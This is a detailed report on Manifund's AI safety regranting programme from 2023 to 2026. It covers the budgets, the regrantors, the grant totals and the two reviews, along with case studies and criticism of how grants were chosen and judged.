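# Manifund's reviews of its own AI safety regranting, 2023 to 2026

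## How Manifund's regranting works, and how much it has granted

Manifund is a US charity based in San Francisco that passes donors' money to small projects. Most of them are in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In one of Manifund's programmes, regranting, a donor gives grant budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone where the money goes. Regrantors usually have another full-time job, often in the field they fund. Manifund publishes each of their grants, called regrants, with the regrantor's name, the amount and the reasons.

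The regranting model comes from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 it invited 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, to spend budgets of roughly $250,000 to a few million dollars each within about six months. The fund thought that large funders miss good opportunities that people closer to the work can see. Its staff screened the regrantors' recommendations, mainly for conflicts of interest and potential harm from projects, and the fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. By mid-June 2022 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed that November.

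Austin Chen had by then cofounded Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. A Future Fund regrantor had made the offer that started Manifold's first investment round. Early in 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Manifold to build a website for a round of small forecasting grants. Chen hired the programmer Rachel Weinberg to work on it, and the site became Manifund. They had met at a conference in August 2022 and married in June 2023, according to Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, a pitch to the start-up investor Y Combinator. In May 2023 they were introduced to an anonymous donor, "D", who liked the Future Fund's programme and wanted to put $1.5 million into something similar. Manifund launched its own regranting programme in July. Chen still runs the charity, while Weinberg now works at Constellation, an AI safety organisation.

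### From recommendation to payment

A regrant can begin with a conversation between a regrantor and someone they already know, or with a proposal on the open call, Manifund's public listing, where anyone may post a project. Several regrantors can fund the same project. In June 2025, three backed AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave $5,000 and praised its explainer on how fast AI is improving. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave $10,000 and thought there was a good chance he would give more later. Chen also gave $10,000. Joel Becker, then at the AI evaluation group METR, joined in July because he wanted tests of AI "in the wild" instead of on self-contained benchmark tasks. He had given $72,000 in four instalments by December.

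None of them needed the others' agreement, but they did need Manifund's, because the money legally passes through the charity. Manifund checks that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. It reserves the right to veto grants for any reason, but expects to defer to its regrantors often. Registered charities and individuals can receive money, as can companies after further checks, but political campaigns and lobbying generally cannot. A regrantor may in some circumstances fund a project that they advise, subject to a stricter review, but generally may not pay their own salary. In AI Digest's case, Chen both cleared the project and contributed $10,000 of his own, announcing the approval and the contribution in the same comment.

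After a grant is approved, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Manifund gets a grant agreement signed and makes the bank transfer. Manifund also acts as fiscal sponsor, lending its charitable status to people who have none. This matters for the typical regrant, which may pay for a researcher's travel or a few months between jobs. Large donors to the programme contribute 5% towards Manifund's running costs.

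Manifund does not make private grants. It refers applicants who want one to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work.

### The money, year by year

In mid-2026, Manifund's data page, *Where regrantors give*, showed that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million since the program began. Each regrantor's contribution to a project counts as a separate grant, so AI Digest alone received seven. The average grant was about $15,000, and the average project received about $25,000.

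| Period | Money available | Granted by regrantors | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | About $2 million at launch | About $1.9 million | 14 at launch, 16 in the year-end review |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | No figure given | About $1.2 million, by subtraction | No figure given |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | $2.1 million ($2.25 million announced) | $2.0 million | 10 announced at first, 14 made grants |

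Manifund's review of 2023 reports $2.012 million in grants that year, including $95,000 from donors who were not regrantors. D paid for five large regranting budgets, and Manifund paid for eleven smaller ones from its own funds, mostly a grant from SFF.

Manifund has not published a comparable total for 2024. Subtracting the 2023 grants and the latest cycle from $5.1 million leaves about $1.2 million for 2024 and the first three months of 2025, give or take $100,000 for rounding. Only a few of these grants appear in Manifund's later posts. The largest of those is $190,000 that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave in January 2024 towards a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models. Hendrycks was also a regrantor in 2023, and if the year-end review already counted this grant, the $1.2 million estimate is $190,000 too low.

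Manifund's 2025 cycle lasted fifteen months. Regrantors gave about $840,000 of the $2.0 million between January and June 2026, including the cycle's biggest grant, $200,000 from Nanda to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million "in 2025", but that total includes the 2026 grants.

Some other figures also differ slightly. Manifund announced in 2025 that it had raised $2.25 million "so far", but the data page gives a budget of $2.1 million. Deducting the 5% for running costs would leave about $2.14 million, which would explain the gap almost exactly, but Manifund has not said that this is the reason. The 2026 post gives the whole programme's budget to date as $5.2 million, while the data page lists $5.1 million deployed. The difference may be the $100,000 or so left unspent in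 the last cycle. By late November 2026, Manifund's home page showed $5.64 million granted through regrantors, out of $18 million that the charity had moved to projects by all routes.

The figure of 22 regrantors is probably a count of people who made at least one grant. Sixteen held budgets in 2023 and at least eleven new people joined later, which makes 27. Three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) do not appear among the cycle's 146 grants at all. Others who were not on that first list do. Added up by regrantor, the index looks like this:

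| Regrantor | Grants, April 2025 to June 2026 | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 |
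| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 |
| Nuño Sempere | 2 | $100 |
| Isaak Freeman | 1 | $100 |

Two of the fourteen regrantors, Nanda and Becker, directed 40% of the money. Many of the others granted close to $100,000 each, the minimum budget Manifund had announced, which suggests that Manifund gave the busiest regrantors a good deal more as the cycle went on. Kidd, who runs the MATS research training programme, and Chen made nearly half of all the grants with about 15% of the money. Most of their grants were tiny, such as $600 to present a poster in Tokyo and $500 for travel to a conference. Across the whole index, about half the grants were for $5,000 or less, while ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43% of the money.

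### How fast the money moves

Manifund has advertised fast regranting since its launch in 2023, when it expected most regrants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. In its 2025 announcement, it promised less than one week "when needed" from the regrantor's recommendation to the money's arrival in the grantee's bank account. Because the two periods start at different points, the figures are not evidence that the process sped up. The 2025 figure is also a best case, so it is little guide to how long a regrant ordinarily takes.

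Manifund has not published measured turnaround times in its announcements, its review of 2023 or its data page. In the review, Manifund says that grantees get their money faster than from some other funders in effective altruism (EA, the movement for doing good on the basis of evidence, from which much AI safety funding comes), but it gives no figure. The data page lists the month of each grant but not the dates when people applied and were paid, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay.

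Two grantees' accounts suggest that Manifund's regranting can be quick. One grantee, responding to Becker's published reflections on being a regrantor, recalled other funders who had paid "literally 9 months after they said they would" and was glad to deal with "prompt, functional people" at Manifund, which itself controls the time between promise and payment. The other account concerns the time between request and promise. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher who later became a regrantor too, needed money for computing in 2023 and wrote to the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who committed $200,000 a couple of days later. Both accounts come from people who were pleased with the result, and applicants who waited a long time or never found a regrantor would have had less reason to write.

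Even with a quick payment process, regrantors can be slow to choose grants. One reader of the launch post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money because finding good applicants is hard work. Chen agreed that this was a top concern. By then, regrantors had held their budgets for a few weeks and were making grants more slowly than Manifund had expected.

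### Criticism at the launch

The same reader, who had experience at the LTFF, also argued that grantmaking is tough work and that regrantors should be paid for it as the sums grew. Manifund's regrantors were all volunteers. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had gone back and forth on this. Paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission each seemed tricky to get right, and Chen suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad, so they chose to launch first and return to the question later. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund asked regrantors for at least five hours a month and did not mention pay. It presented the part-time arrangement as an advantage because experts could keep their day jobs.

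The reader also wanted at least one full-time person to gather information about applicants for all the regrantors, along with follow-up visits to grantees and a list of expert advisers. Without this support, each regrantor has to investigate alone, and two of them may ask the same applicant the same questions. Chen was open to the idea but unsure what regrantors would then do besides scouting. Manifund, then a team of two, later sought money for a similar role. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* proposed a full-time grantmaker who would evaluate grants and assess the regrantors. Manifund's review of 2023 lists its pitches to Open Philanthropy as unsuccessful. By late 2026, however, its home page listed a senior researcher who also handles operations.

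Another commenter thought the choice of regrantors was too narrow. The case for regranting rests on the regrantors' networks, and if these overlap, the programme will keep finding the same projects as other funders. The commenter saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and little representation of Asia, and asked for more women, more people from the humanities and perhaps a sceptic of longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. A regrantor who did live in Latin America replied that this had basically no effect on their grants, and that a range of knowledge about opportunities is what matters. Manifund largely agreed about geography. It called the first group "extremely US/Bay Area-centric", regretted that even Britain was barely represented, and asked for names of possible regrantors.

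Manifund then added Renan Araujo, citing his contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America in its announcement of the appointment. The 2025 announcement included geographic coverage among the criteria for choosing regrantors. Progress seems to have been limited, though. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund's list of people it would like for 2026, includes only one person in the category for unusual networks, a student working at Constellation, and Manifund admitted that it could use more.

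The sharpest exchange was about Weinberg, who had received a $50,000 budget despite having no grantmaking experience. An anonymous commenter asked whether Manifund was giving privileges to friends and whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen explained that D had nominated the holders of the $400,000 budgets and Manifund had picked the rest, and that he and Weinberg had taken budgets mainly to test their own website as real users. They had told their main donor in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that she would not have been hired as a grantmaker anywhere else. But she said that using the site had led to many improvements, and that the money would otherwise have stayed in a bank account. Another reader doubted that testing software required $50,000 and suggested $10,000. Chen replied that $10,000 covers a month or two of someone's salary, or about one regrant.

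## The review of 2023: large and small budgets compared

In early 2024 Manifund reviewed its first year and gave each of its programmes a mark out of ten. Regranting got 7, as did impact certificates, which let investors buy a share of any prize a charitable project might later win. The open call got 6. The lowest mark, 2, went to an attempt to sell certificates in essays entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. Manifund did not explain how it arrived at the marks, so they are best read as the staff's impressions.

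Manifund graded the regrantors with large budgets separately from those with small ones. D nominated the five with large budgets: Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume of the AI company Anthropic, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks. Manifund chose the eleven with small budgets itself and gave them a slightly better grade.

| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
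| Budget each | Up to about $400,000 | About $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Initiated per $1 million | 3.6 | 27.5 |
| Manifund's mark | 7/10 | 8/10 |

Both groups initiated exactly one grant per person, but the small regrantors had on average about an eighth as much money each, so they initiated nearly eight times as many grants per dollar. This ratio reflects only the difference in budgets. It would be the same if the large regrantors had been just as energetic and had made bigger grants.

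The ratio also isn't evidence of quality. Two months after his first $200,000 for Ethan Perez's research, Aschenbrenner gave another $200,000, because he had seen progress and Perez still needed money. That one project received as much as the entire small pool, but in a count of grants it has the same weight as a report on a Chinese cybersecurity agency, for which Joel Becker and Renan Araujo gave $1,500 each. Some grants also belong to both groups. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, got $310,000 from Hume, Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor with a small budget, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023).

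### Why the large regrantors were less active

Manifund gave the lower mark mostly because the large regrantors participated less. They tended to make fewer grants and talk less with the others. Manifund said this was because D had picked people with excellent credentials and judgement, who are busy, and $400,000 is too little to justify much of their time.

Becker, who had a $50,000 budget, later estimated that a process like his would have taken about 59 hours without the extra time he spent on it for fun. At the same rate, a $400,000 budget would take about 470 hours, or 18 hours a week for six months. This is surely too high, because large grants need less work per dollar than small ones, but it suggests why someone with a demanding job might not look very hard for projects.

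Still, the size of the budget can't be the whole explanation, since regrantors with an eighth of the money put in more effort. The groups also differed in how they were selected. Several of the small regrantors, including Becker, Araujo, Ryan Kidd and Nuño Sempere, had applied for the role, whereas D chose those with large budgets. Manifund called its approach "hits-based delegating", a variant of hits-based giving in which it gave budgets to many people with little or no record as grantmakers and expected some to do nothing. Some did nothing or withdrew. Because budget, seniority and selection method all varied together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

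Hubinger, the most active large regrantor, was the exception. He made nine grants, all in technical AI safety, and Manifund increased his budget so he could keep making them. On Manifund's page for a project by the independent researcher Lawrence Chan, Hubinger wrote that he would fund all of it, but that his budget was running low. Much of the pool for large regrantors was still unspent at the time.

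Slow grantmaking had worried Manifund from the start. In *what we're funding (week 1)*, Austin Chen (2023) reported that regrantors had committed about $70,000 across six grants in the first week, and that he was least happy with the pace. He guessed that the causes were busy regrantors, slow write-ups and funder chicken, in which each funder holds back from a good project, hoping another will pay. Manifund's remedy was an evening "grantathon" at which regrantors would write up grants together.

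By 2025 Manifund was looking for regrantors with time to spare. It softened this a little in its list of people it would like for 2026, arguing that even quite busy people can be great regrantors, especially if their jobs bring them good opportunities. It also proposed starting budgets of $50,000, the same size as the small budgets it gave in 2023.

### The year-end rush

Until the last couple of weeks of 2023, Manifund expected much of the large regrantors' money to go unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave sent in a burst of recommendations that used up their budgets. Manifund was glad the money had gone to projects but thought the timing was a bad sign, because the best opportunities of the year were unlikely to have all appeared in December. The regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier, or funded the same ones sooner.

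The rush also produced more recommendations than Manifund could pay for. Manifund rejected two that it would have approved at any other time, and apologised to the applicants because it may have raised false expectations. This probably happened because the five budgets, of up to $400,000 each, could total $2 million, while the pool held only $1.4 million. Manifund could cover them only if some regrantors left money unspent.

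Manifund drew its own lesson about deadlines. At the launch, it had announced that the round would end when the money ran out or after six months. A regrantor who expects to lose an unspent budget has little reason to spend it before the final week, and then has a reason to spend it on whatever is available. Manifund said it would bear this in mind if it set up budgets again.

The 2025 cycle had no such rush. Regrantors gave only about 5% of its money in the last two months, judging by the grants listed on Manifund's data page. It is unclear whether Manifund had changed the rules on expiry or the new regrantors were more active.

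### How Manifund judged the grants

D reviewed the programme at its midpoint, in September 2023, and thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. D was open to renewing it, "pending other considerations". This is the review's only outside assessment, and it excludes much of the money, which was granted later in the year-end rush.

The staff were frank about their own position. Regranting hands decisions to people who know more than Manifund does, so Manifund is badly placed to check those decisions. Its impression was that quality was "pretty high". In support, it said that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions:

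- someone with special knowledge of the team or the work had evaluated it, and Manifund was comfortable deferring to that person;
- it would not have happened otherwise, or would have happened too late;
- it was an obviously good grant of the kind the LTFF would make.

This test is easy to pass. Manifund chose regrantors for their special knowledge, so nearly any grant in a regrantor's own field meets the condition about expertise, whether or not the grant was wise. The condition about the LTFF is also in tension with the one about counterfactual effect, because if the LTFF would have made a grant anyway, Manifund's money may have changed little. No condition concerns what grantees achieved, which would have been hard to judge so soon. Manifund did not count how many grants met each condition.

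Special knowledge often came with personal ties. Two of the three large grants that Manifund highlighted went to people the regrantor had mentored. Hubinger gave $100,000 to a team led by his former mentee Jesse Hoogland, which became the research group Timaeus and later grew far larger. Gleave gave $10,500 to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, whom he had mentored and still worked with, for a guide to singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how AI models learn. Both regrantors knew the recipients' abilities far better than a stranger could, but so would a regrantor who merely favoured friends. Becker was more cautious about a biosecurity project run by someone with whom he had a conflict of interest. He put in no money himself but recommended it to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who gave it $41,700.

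Chen had set a stricter standard for regranting in July 2023, when he asked another funder, Lightspeed Grants, for $500,000. He wanted to move roughly $10 million by the end of the year to grants that Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF would consider at least comparable with their own. Regrantors moved about a fifth of that, and the review contains no assessment by any of those funders.

Sempere (2023), in *Quick thoughts on Manifund’s application to Open Philanthropy*, similarly suggested comparing Manifund's 2023 grants with those of EA Funds (the LTFF's parent organisation), SFF and Open Philanthropy. He thought Manifund's value was still to be determined. In his view, it used engineering time of Chen's that was highly valuable elsewhere, but it could do far better than EA Funds through sheer technical competence. Sempere disclosed that his own $50,000 budget might colour his opinion.

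Sempere saved a copy of the application that includes Manifund's draft notes, which list things it did less well than other funders. One was being really careful about where the money goes. Manifund compared itself to a drug regulator that checks only for safety, and left regrantors to judge whether grants would work. It also did not screen the small regrantors very rigorously. It took applications, held interviews, consulted effective altruism's community health team and then was willing to take risks. Manifund sensibly concluded in the notes that it should be more careful about increasing budgets than about handing out the first $50,000.

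In the review, Manifund asked readers whether its assessment of quality seemed accurate. Nobody answered on the EA Forum, where the only comment is a summary generated by the forum's software.

### The argument over Holly Elmore

Readers had argued more readily in July 2023, when Manifund was still asking for money for particular people. In his first weekly newsletter, Austin Chen listed Holly Elmore's proposal among his favourites in need of funding. Elmore had left the research organisation Rethink Priorities to build a public movement for a moratorium on frontier AI. She was asking for $85,000, including $50,000 for six months' salary, according to Manifund's project page. Because US charities may do only limited lobbying, she had already removed activities that a charity could not fund from the proposal, and Manifund was still working out how much it could support.

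Chen wrote that Elmore had a "stellar track record" at Rethink Priorities and in Harvard's effective altruism group. Zach Stein-Perlman, a self-described fan of Elmore, called this hagiography in a comment that got more votes than the newsletter. Stein-Perlman said her published work at Rethink Priorities seemed typical and doubted that Chen knew anything about her work at Harvard. Chen had also cited Elmore's launch of a GoFundMe appeal as a sign of entrepreneurial spirit, but Stein-Perlman thought this was no real evidence of success.

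Another reader found it needlessly aggressive, since newsletters naturally show people in their best light. Stein-Perlman replied that this newsletter was also asking for money, and that one-sided requests for money were a problem. A third reader said hype would make them less likely to give, because they had no time to work out how exaggerated each description was and did not know Manifund well enough to defer to it.

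Chen wanted to know exactly what they disagreed about. He expected Manifund to be happy, a year later, that it had funded Elmore. Stein-Perlman expected her mostly to fail, because most advocacy does, but agreed that Chen would probably still think the grant had been reasonable. This is a weakness in Chen's standard, because if he would be happy with the grant even after it failed, his being happy would not show whether it had worked. Elmore took no offence. She said it was important to question such praise when money was at stake, and partly agreed that her work at Rethink Priorities had not been unusually impactful.

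Manifund had not yet approved any grant to her. Becker then gave her $2,500, his first regrant, and Chen contributed from his own budget. She is not among the early successes that Manifund celebrated in 2026.

### Fundraising and support for grantees

Manifund judged its fundraising more harshly. It had hoped that good regrants would persuade other people to donate to regrantors' budgets, but this hardly happened. About forty individuals gave $95,000 through the site in 2023, overwhelmingly to particular projects, and Becker saw only one person donate to regrantors. In its launch announcement, Manifund had presented regranting as a way for donors to leave difficult decisions to people they trusted, but most of the small donors preferred to choose projects themselves.

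Manifund had no more success with large institutions. In August 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million: $3 million for regrantors, $1.5 million for impact certificates and other experiments, and $500,000 for running costs. It wanted to expand from 15 regrantors averaging $120,000 each to 25 averaging $200,000, and said its existing regrantors already had a long list of projects better than the weakest grants the LTFF was making. That was probably true of some of the projects, but four months later Manifund was worried that the regrantors with large budgets would not spend what they had. Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed Grants and Y Combinator all turned Manifund down. Manifund also admitted that it had never seriously tried to find donors outside effective altruism, such as technology founders and traders, although it had been talking about this for some time.

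Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, an early 2024 application for running costs, announced a second regranting round of $1.5 million for that April. Manifund has not published a review of that round. Regrantors gave an estimated $1.2 million between January 2024 and March 2025, which suggests that the round was smaller than planned or that the money took a long time to spend.

The other failure Manifund admitted was its lack of support for grantees after they were paid. It thought it was only slightly better than other funders at giving feedback. As far as it could tell, grantees and regrantors had little further contact once a grant was made, and Manifund itself offered no further help. One exception was Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who sent monthly updates to Abramovitch, who had given him $25,000. Manifund considered asking regrantors to check in every month, or running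 a programme for grantees like Y Combinator's for start-ups. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund presented feedback, introductions and mentorship from regrantors as a reason to fund the regranting programme, but gave no evidence that regrantors had begun to provide them more often.

### Joel Becker's year as a small regrantor

In his published reflections on the programme, which Manifund linked to from its review, Becker dated his regranting to the second half of 2022. This must be a mistake, because the programme began in July 2023 and Chen announced Becker's appointment that month. Manifund's *Joel Becker* page shows a $50,000 budget, which he divided among eight projects. The largest share, $17,550 in five instalments, went to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology.

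Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage. He had previously run a selective fellowship and thought that picking people for grants would be similar. But only one of the eight grants came from asking his network for recommendations. Only one other, $7,200 to the philosopher Robert Long for research on AI consciousness, came from private knowledge that he would have had anyway. Becker suspected that good leads come from talking to people in person, and he had been isolated in 2023. His budget may also have been too small to attract the best ideas, since people don't suggest founding an organisation to someone who can offer only a fraction of $50,000. And people who are asked for recommendations are not usually looking for new projects.

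Even so, he was content with his choices. He had looked for small, obscure or politically awkward projects that other funders might miss. Three of his grantees, including Long, would not have asked anyone for money without him. He was the first donor to nearly all his projects, and most later raised significant sums from others. Their later fundraising is better evidence of his good taste than anything in Manifund's three conditions, although his support, as well as the projects' merits, may have influenced later funders. He also left some promising proposals to people who could judge them better, and all of those proposals got funding.

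His main worry was that regrantors would run out of good ideas faster than a central funder as their budgets grew. Each sees a limited supply of opportunities, so their first few grants look unusually strong. Chen disagreed, as he thought most of the small regrantors could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year effectively, and pointed out that Manifund could also grow by adding people. Abramovitch was confident of spending more than $500,000 a year, and thought bigger budgets would let regrantors fully fund projects instead of giving $1,000 or $2,000 and hoping that others would follow.

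Becker said he could comfortably give away about $1 million part-time and had already passed up more than $200,000 of grants he would have liked to make. But his returns had fallen sharply after about the first $10,000. The grant to Long was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. After that, a donor was relying on his taste and no longer on anything only he knew. If other regrantors are like him, Manifund would do better to give small budgets to many people than large ones to a few.

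He was also sceptical that the others had so many good grants waiting. He said more than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, Apollo Research and the LTFF, none of which seemed to him to need regranting in particular. Manifund's figures make that share plausible. MATS raised $190,000 through the site and Apollo $335,000 from regrantors, together about a quarter of the year's grants before counting the LTFF. Another commenter blamed the LTFF donations on a matching offer that had drawn money away from other projects. Manifund later came to share part of Becker's view. In 2025 it said it was less excited about Hubinger's grant to MATS than about his grants to the researchers he had mentored there, who had less money and were less well known.

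## The 2025 review: three grants that suited regranting and three that did not

Manifund published its next review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, in spring 2025. In it, Jesse Richardson chose three grants that had suited regranting and three that had not. Richardson had just joined Manifund from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and described the post as "low-confidence, hot takes". Austin Chen added comments. The post was also an appeal for money, as Manifund was still looking for donors to its 2025 cycle.

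Richardson considered both whether each project was good and whether a regrantor's budget was the right way to fund it. The three poor fits were mainly poor uses of a regrantor's budget. Richardson thought well of all three organisations, and Chen said some of them deserved much more funding. Richardson thought regranting suits young projects that need money quickly, projects that Open Philanthropy might miss, and projects that a regrantor is unusually well placed to judge. Chen compared good regrants to an angel investor's early bet on an undervalued start-up, and the poor fits to top-ups for companies that had already raised plenty.

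| Grant | From regrantors | Regrantors | Was the project good? | Did regranting suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch, Ryan Kidd | Yes | Yes |
| ChinaTalk | $37,000 | Joel Becker, Evan Hubinger | Yes | Yes |
| Shallow review of AI safety 2024 | $9,000 | Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd | Yes, though the result was slightly disappointing | Yes |
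| Epoch AI benchmark | $200,000 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Doubtful, as it might speed up AI development | No |
| AI Frontiers | $250,000 | Dan Hendrycks | Promising | No |
| SaferAI | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | Good work, but perhaps growing too fast | Probably not yet |

### The good fits

Timaeus wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing as a way to make AI safer. Hubinger had mentored Timaeus's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and donors to the programme could benefit from what Hubinger knew privately as a result. By 2025 Timaeus and its collaborators had published many papers and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Richardson concluded that the approach had proved worthwhile, but admitted to being poorly placed to judge the research.

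Hoogland said the money had let the team start months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" it had helped them win later grants. These included $500,000 from SFF, which Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received anyway. In the review, Manifund therefore claimed only that the grant had given Timaeus an earlier start and more financial security. It claimed far more for the grant in 2026, after Timaeus's merger.

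ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, was running the publication part-time on $35,000 a year, with no outside funding. In his Manifund proposal, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he asked for $150,000 to replace his consulting income and hire a full-time fellow to cover China and AI safety. Becker, a long-time listener to the podcast, could not understand why nobody else had funded ChinaTalk, and considered whether other funders knew something he didn't.

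After a call with Schneider, Becker decided that the reasons other funders had not supported the project did not count against it. Many were afraid of China as a subject, partly for political reasons, and funders in effective altruism avoided anything that resembled an AI race. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was enthusiastic but too busy to consider such a small grant. Schneider had also only recently begun to ask for money. Becker then consulted a China expert and a senior researcher. Both favoured the grant, and he offered $10,000. When he later offered another $5,000, he had become "more bearish" but still broadly agreed with his original reasoning.

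Richardson was impressed that ChinaTalk had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and translated an interview with its chief executive, before DeepSeek alarmed Western markets in January 2025. ChinaTalk's newsletter had also grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 since the first regrant. But Schneider had written in his application that his audience grew by 140% in the previous year, so the later growth is not evidence that the grant sped it up. The regrants were much too small to pay for the fellow, who would have cost $85,000.

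By 2026 ChinaTalk had five full-time staff, and Manifund said its money had let Schneider spend less time on consulting. ChinaTalk now lists Coefficient Giving and Anthropic among its past funders. This supports Becker's judgement that ChinaTalk's early lack of money did not reflect the quality of its work.

The smallest of the six grants paid for a survey of current research. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a guide he had co-written the year before. Nanda gave $8,000, according to his Manifund page, and that leaves $1,000 from Kidd. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy saw a post by Chen about the project and arranged another $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. Richardson liked that a quick, small regrant had started the project and drawn attention to it.

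Nanda was less sure that it was a particularly good grant. When he made it, he thought such lists were useful to newcomers, mainly as collections of links, but doubted that much had changed since 2023, so he paid only for the cheapest version. After seeing the result, Richardson partly shared his doubts about the project's value. The post appeared on 29 December 2024 and got about half as many votes on the discussion site LessWrong as its predecessor. In his final report on Manifund, Leech wrote that only one entry had needed notable edits. A planned glossy version for policymakers never appeared, and the surplus went towards the following year's edition.

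It's also unclear how much the regrants changed. Leech and his co-author did the 2023 edition without funding and failed to get paid for it afterwards, so they might have updated it anyway. Putz pointed out that the project would have been eligible for an existing Open Philanthropy programme. Still, the guide has continued with *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, and Leech, now a regrantor, has since used his budget to pay in full for another edition by his former collaborators. On Manifund he disclosed the connection and said neither he nor his company would take any of the money.

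### The poor fits

Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, received its $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test for AI models. In *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* on Manifund, Aschenbrenner argued that credible tests of abilities such as automated AI research would help inform policymakers. He said very little about the benchmark itself because Epoch did not want anyone to beat it to the idea.

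Richardson disliked the secrecy, which made it hard for other funders to join in, and would have preferred a smaller grant or several regrantors. Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Richardson wondered whether they had left this project out because they valued it less. Aschenbrenner had said the funding gap existed because benchmarks are especially expensive to make.

Richardson also objected to the project itself. AI companies increasingly train models on problems with answers that a computer can score, so a good benchmark may also help them build more capable models. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch benchmark, and had exclusive access to most of it. Outsiders did not know who would own the new one. Kidd argued the opposite in a comment on Manifund, saying that people who worried about Epoch should want to fund it through Manifund to make it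 less dependent on OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner expected the pilot in spring 2025 and the full benchmark that summer, but the grant's page has no updates since its approval. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists the money only as "Pilot for New Benchmark". Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses two newer benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and it is unclear whether the other, MirrorCode, is connected to Aschenbrenner's grant. Almost two years later, outsiders cannot tell whether Richardson's worry was justified.

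Hendrycks's $250,000 went to AI Frontiers, which publishes articles on AI safety for a wide audience and is run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS planned to spend the money on staff and marketing. The Manifund proposal, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, named Hendrycks as a member of the team. He disclosed that he would advise the project, and later became its editor-in-chief.

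Richardson liked the first articles and thought the grant was a reasonable use of money. But donors who admire Hendrycks's own work can give to CAIS directly, and those who give him a regranting budget presumably want him to find good work by other people.

Hendrycks disputed the inclusion of AI Frontiers because it had launched only a couple of weeks earlier. He said his grant for the WMDP benchmark would have been a better example, since it was similar but had had time to prove itself. But Richardson didn't think AI Frontiers was a bad project. The objection was that CAIS could have raised the money without a regrantor, which would be true even if the project became a great success. Richardson did concede that a big success might make the way CAIS had funded it seem unimportant.

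In its 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors, Manifund placed Hendrycks among past regrantors whose grants "looked good" and credited him with AI Frontiers as well as WMDP. This fits Richardson's praise for AI Frontiers, but Manifund did not explain why it no longer minded that Hendrycks had funded his own organisation. It also gave no results for AI Frontiers, and the project's page has no closing report.

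SaferAI researches how to manage risks from AI and rates AI companies on how well they do it. Richardson worried that its leaders were inexperienced and that it was growing quickly while taking on several kinds of work at once, a weakness Gleave himself had identified. Richardson argued that money does less for an organisation that is also short of management capacity than for one that lacks only money. Paying the executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants, seemed a more straightforward use of the funds than hiring junior staff.

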